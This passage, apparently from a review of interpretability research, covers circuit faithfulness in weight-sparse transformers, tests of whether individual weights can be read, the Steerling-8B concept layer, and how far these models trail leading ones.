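Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that the circuits were not fully faithful by the strictest tests. They had also removed each circuit from the full model and found that the model's performance collapsed. This shows that the circuit's nodes matter, but not that they play the same role in the full model as they do alone. In response to the replication, a researcher who works on splitting networks into simpler parts reported similar problems. He recommended testing a circuit while removing random or deliberately difficult combinations of the other nodes, so that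 its performance can't depend on one convenient choice of what to remove.

### Reading individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a large text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule is that the current word is "import" or "from".

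They then test the rule by switching the weight on only where the rule applies, which should undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight. Switching it on only where the rule doesn't apply should undo at most 25%. The rule must cover no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would otherwise pass the first test.

The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed on new text. The stricter test uses ten separate samples and requires a reliably high average.

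| | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes more of the weights readable, but 85% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model still lacked a reliable description. The true share of readable weights may be higher, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". But each rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation, so a reader who knew all the rules still couldn't work out the model's next word.

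### A readable last layer at a larger scale

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, took a less demanding approach with a far larger one. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with eight billion parameters that can trace each token to concepts people understand. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. An ordinary transformer processes the text, and an extra layer then divides the result into parts that add up exactly:

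score of a token = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 labeled concepts. Steerling fills in hidden tokens a block at a time instead of strictly predicting the next one, so its loss isn't directly comparable with the perplexities above. Its average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The comparison can't separate the effect of the extra layer from the effect of less training.

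Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that the layer does not worsen predictions more in larger models. The evidence for this is weak. Their fitted curves imply that, with unlimited size and data, a next-word model would reach a loss of 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it, a bigger improvement than a restriction should produce. They explain that the concept library, at 89% of the parameters, overloaded the smallest models, so the models with the layer seem to improve unusually fast as they grow.

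The concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the size of the scores, but that figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels. For the known concepts, a language model rated the match between each label and the tokens its concept favours at an average of 3.77 out of 5. In a forum thread also titled *Steerling-8B*, a commenter objected that training the layer to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts don't drive its decisions. The sum is exact, so the concepts do affect the output. The more serious concern is that training can pack information into a concept's signal that its label doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues try to limit this by sometimes replacing the model's signals with the correct labels during training.

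Even if every label were accurate, the transformer that detects the concepts would still be a black box. The concept layer has only about 4% of the parameters. Steerling is therefore readable in the same limited sense as a prototype network for images.

### Distance from the leading models

No single score measures the gap between these models and the best black boxes, because they work with different vocabularies and texts, but the difference in ability is plain. OpenAI's sparse transformers have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and process at most 256 tokens of Python at a time, while the leading models of late 2026 write and test whole programs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the sparse models as much smaller than leading ones, with large parts of their calculations still unexplained. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable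 as GPT-3, which came out in 2020, so by that standard their current models are more than six years behind. Steerling is much closer to ordinary language models, but it nearly matches only other small open models, which are far behind the leaders.
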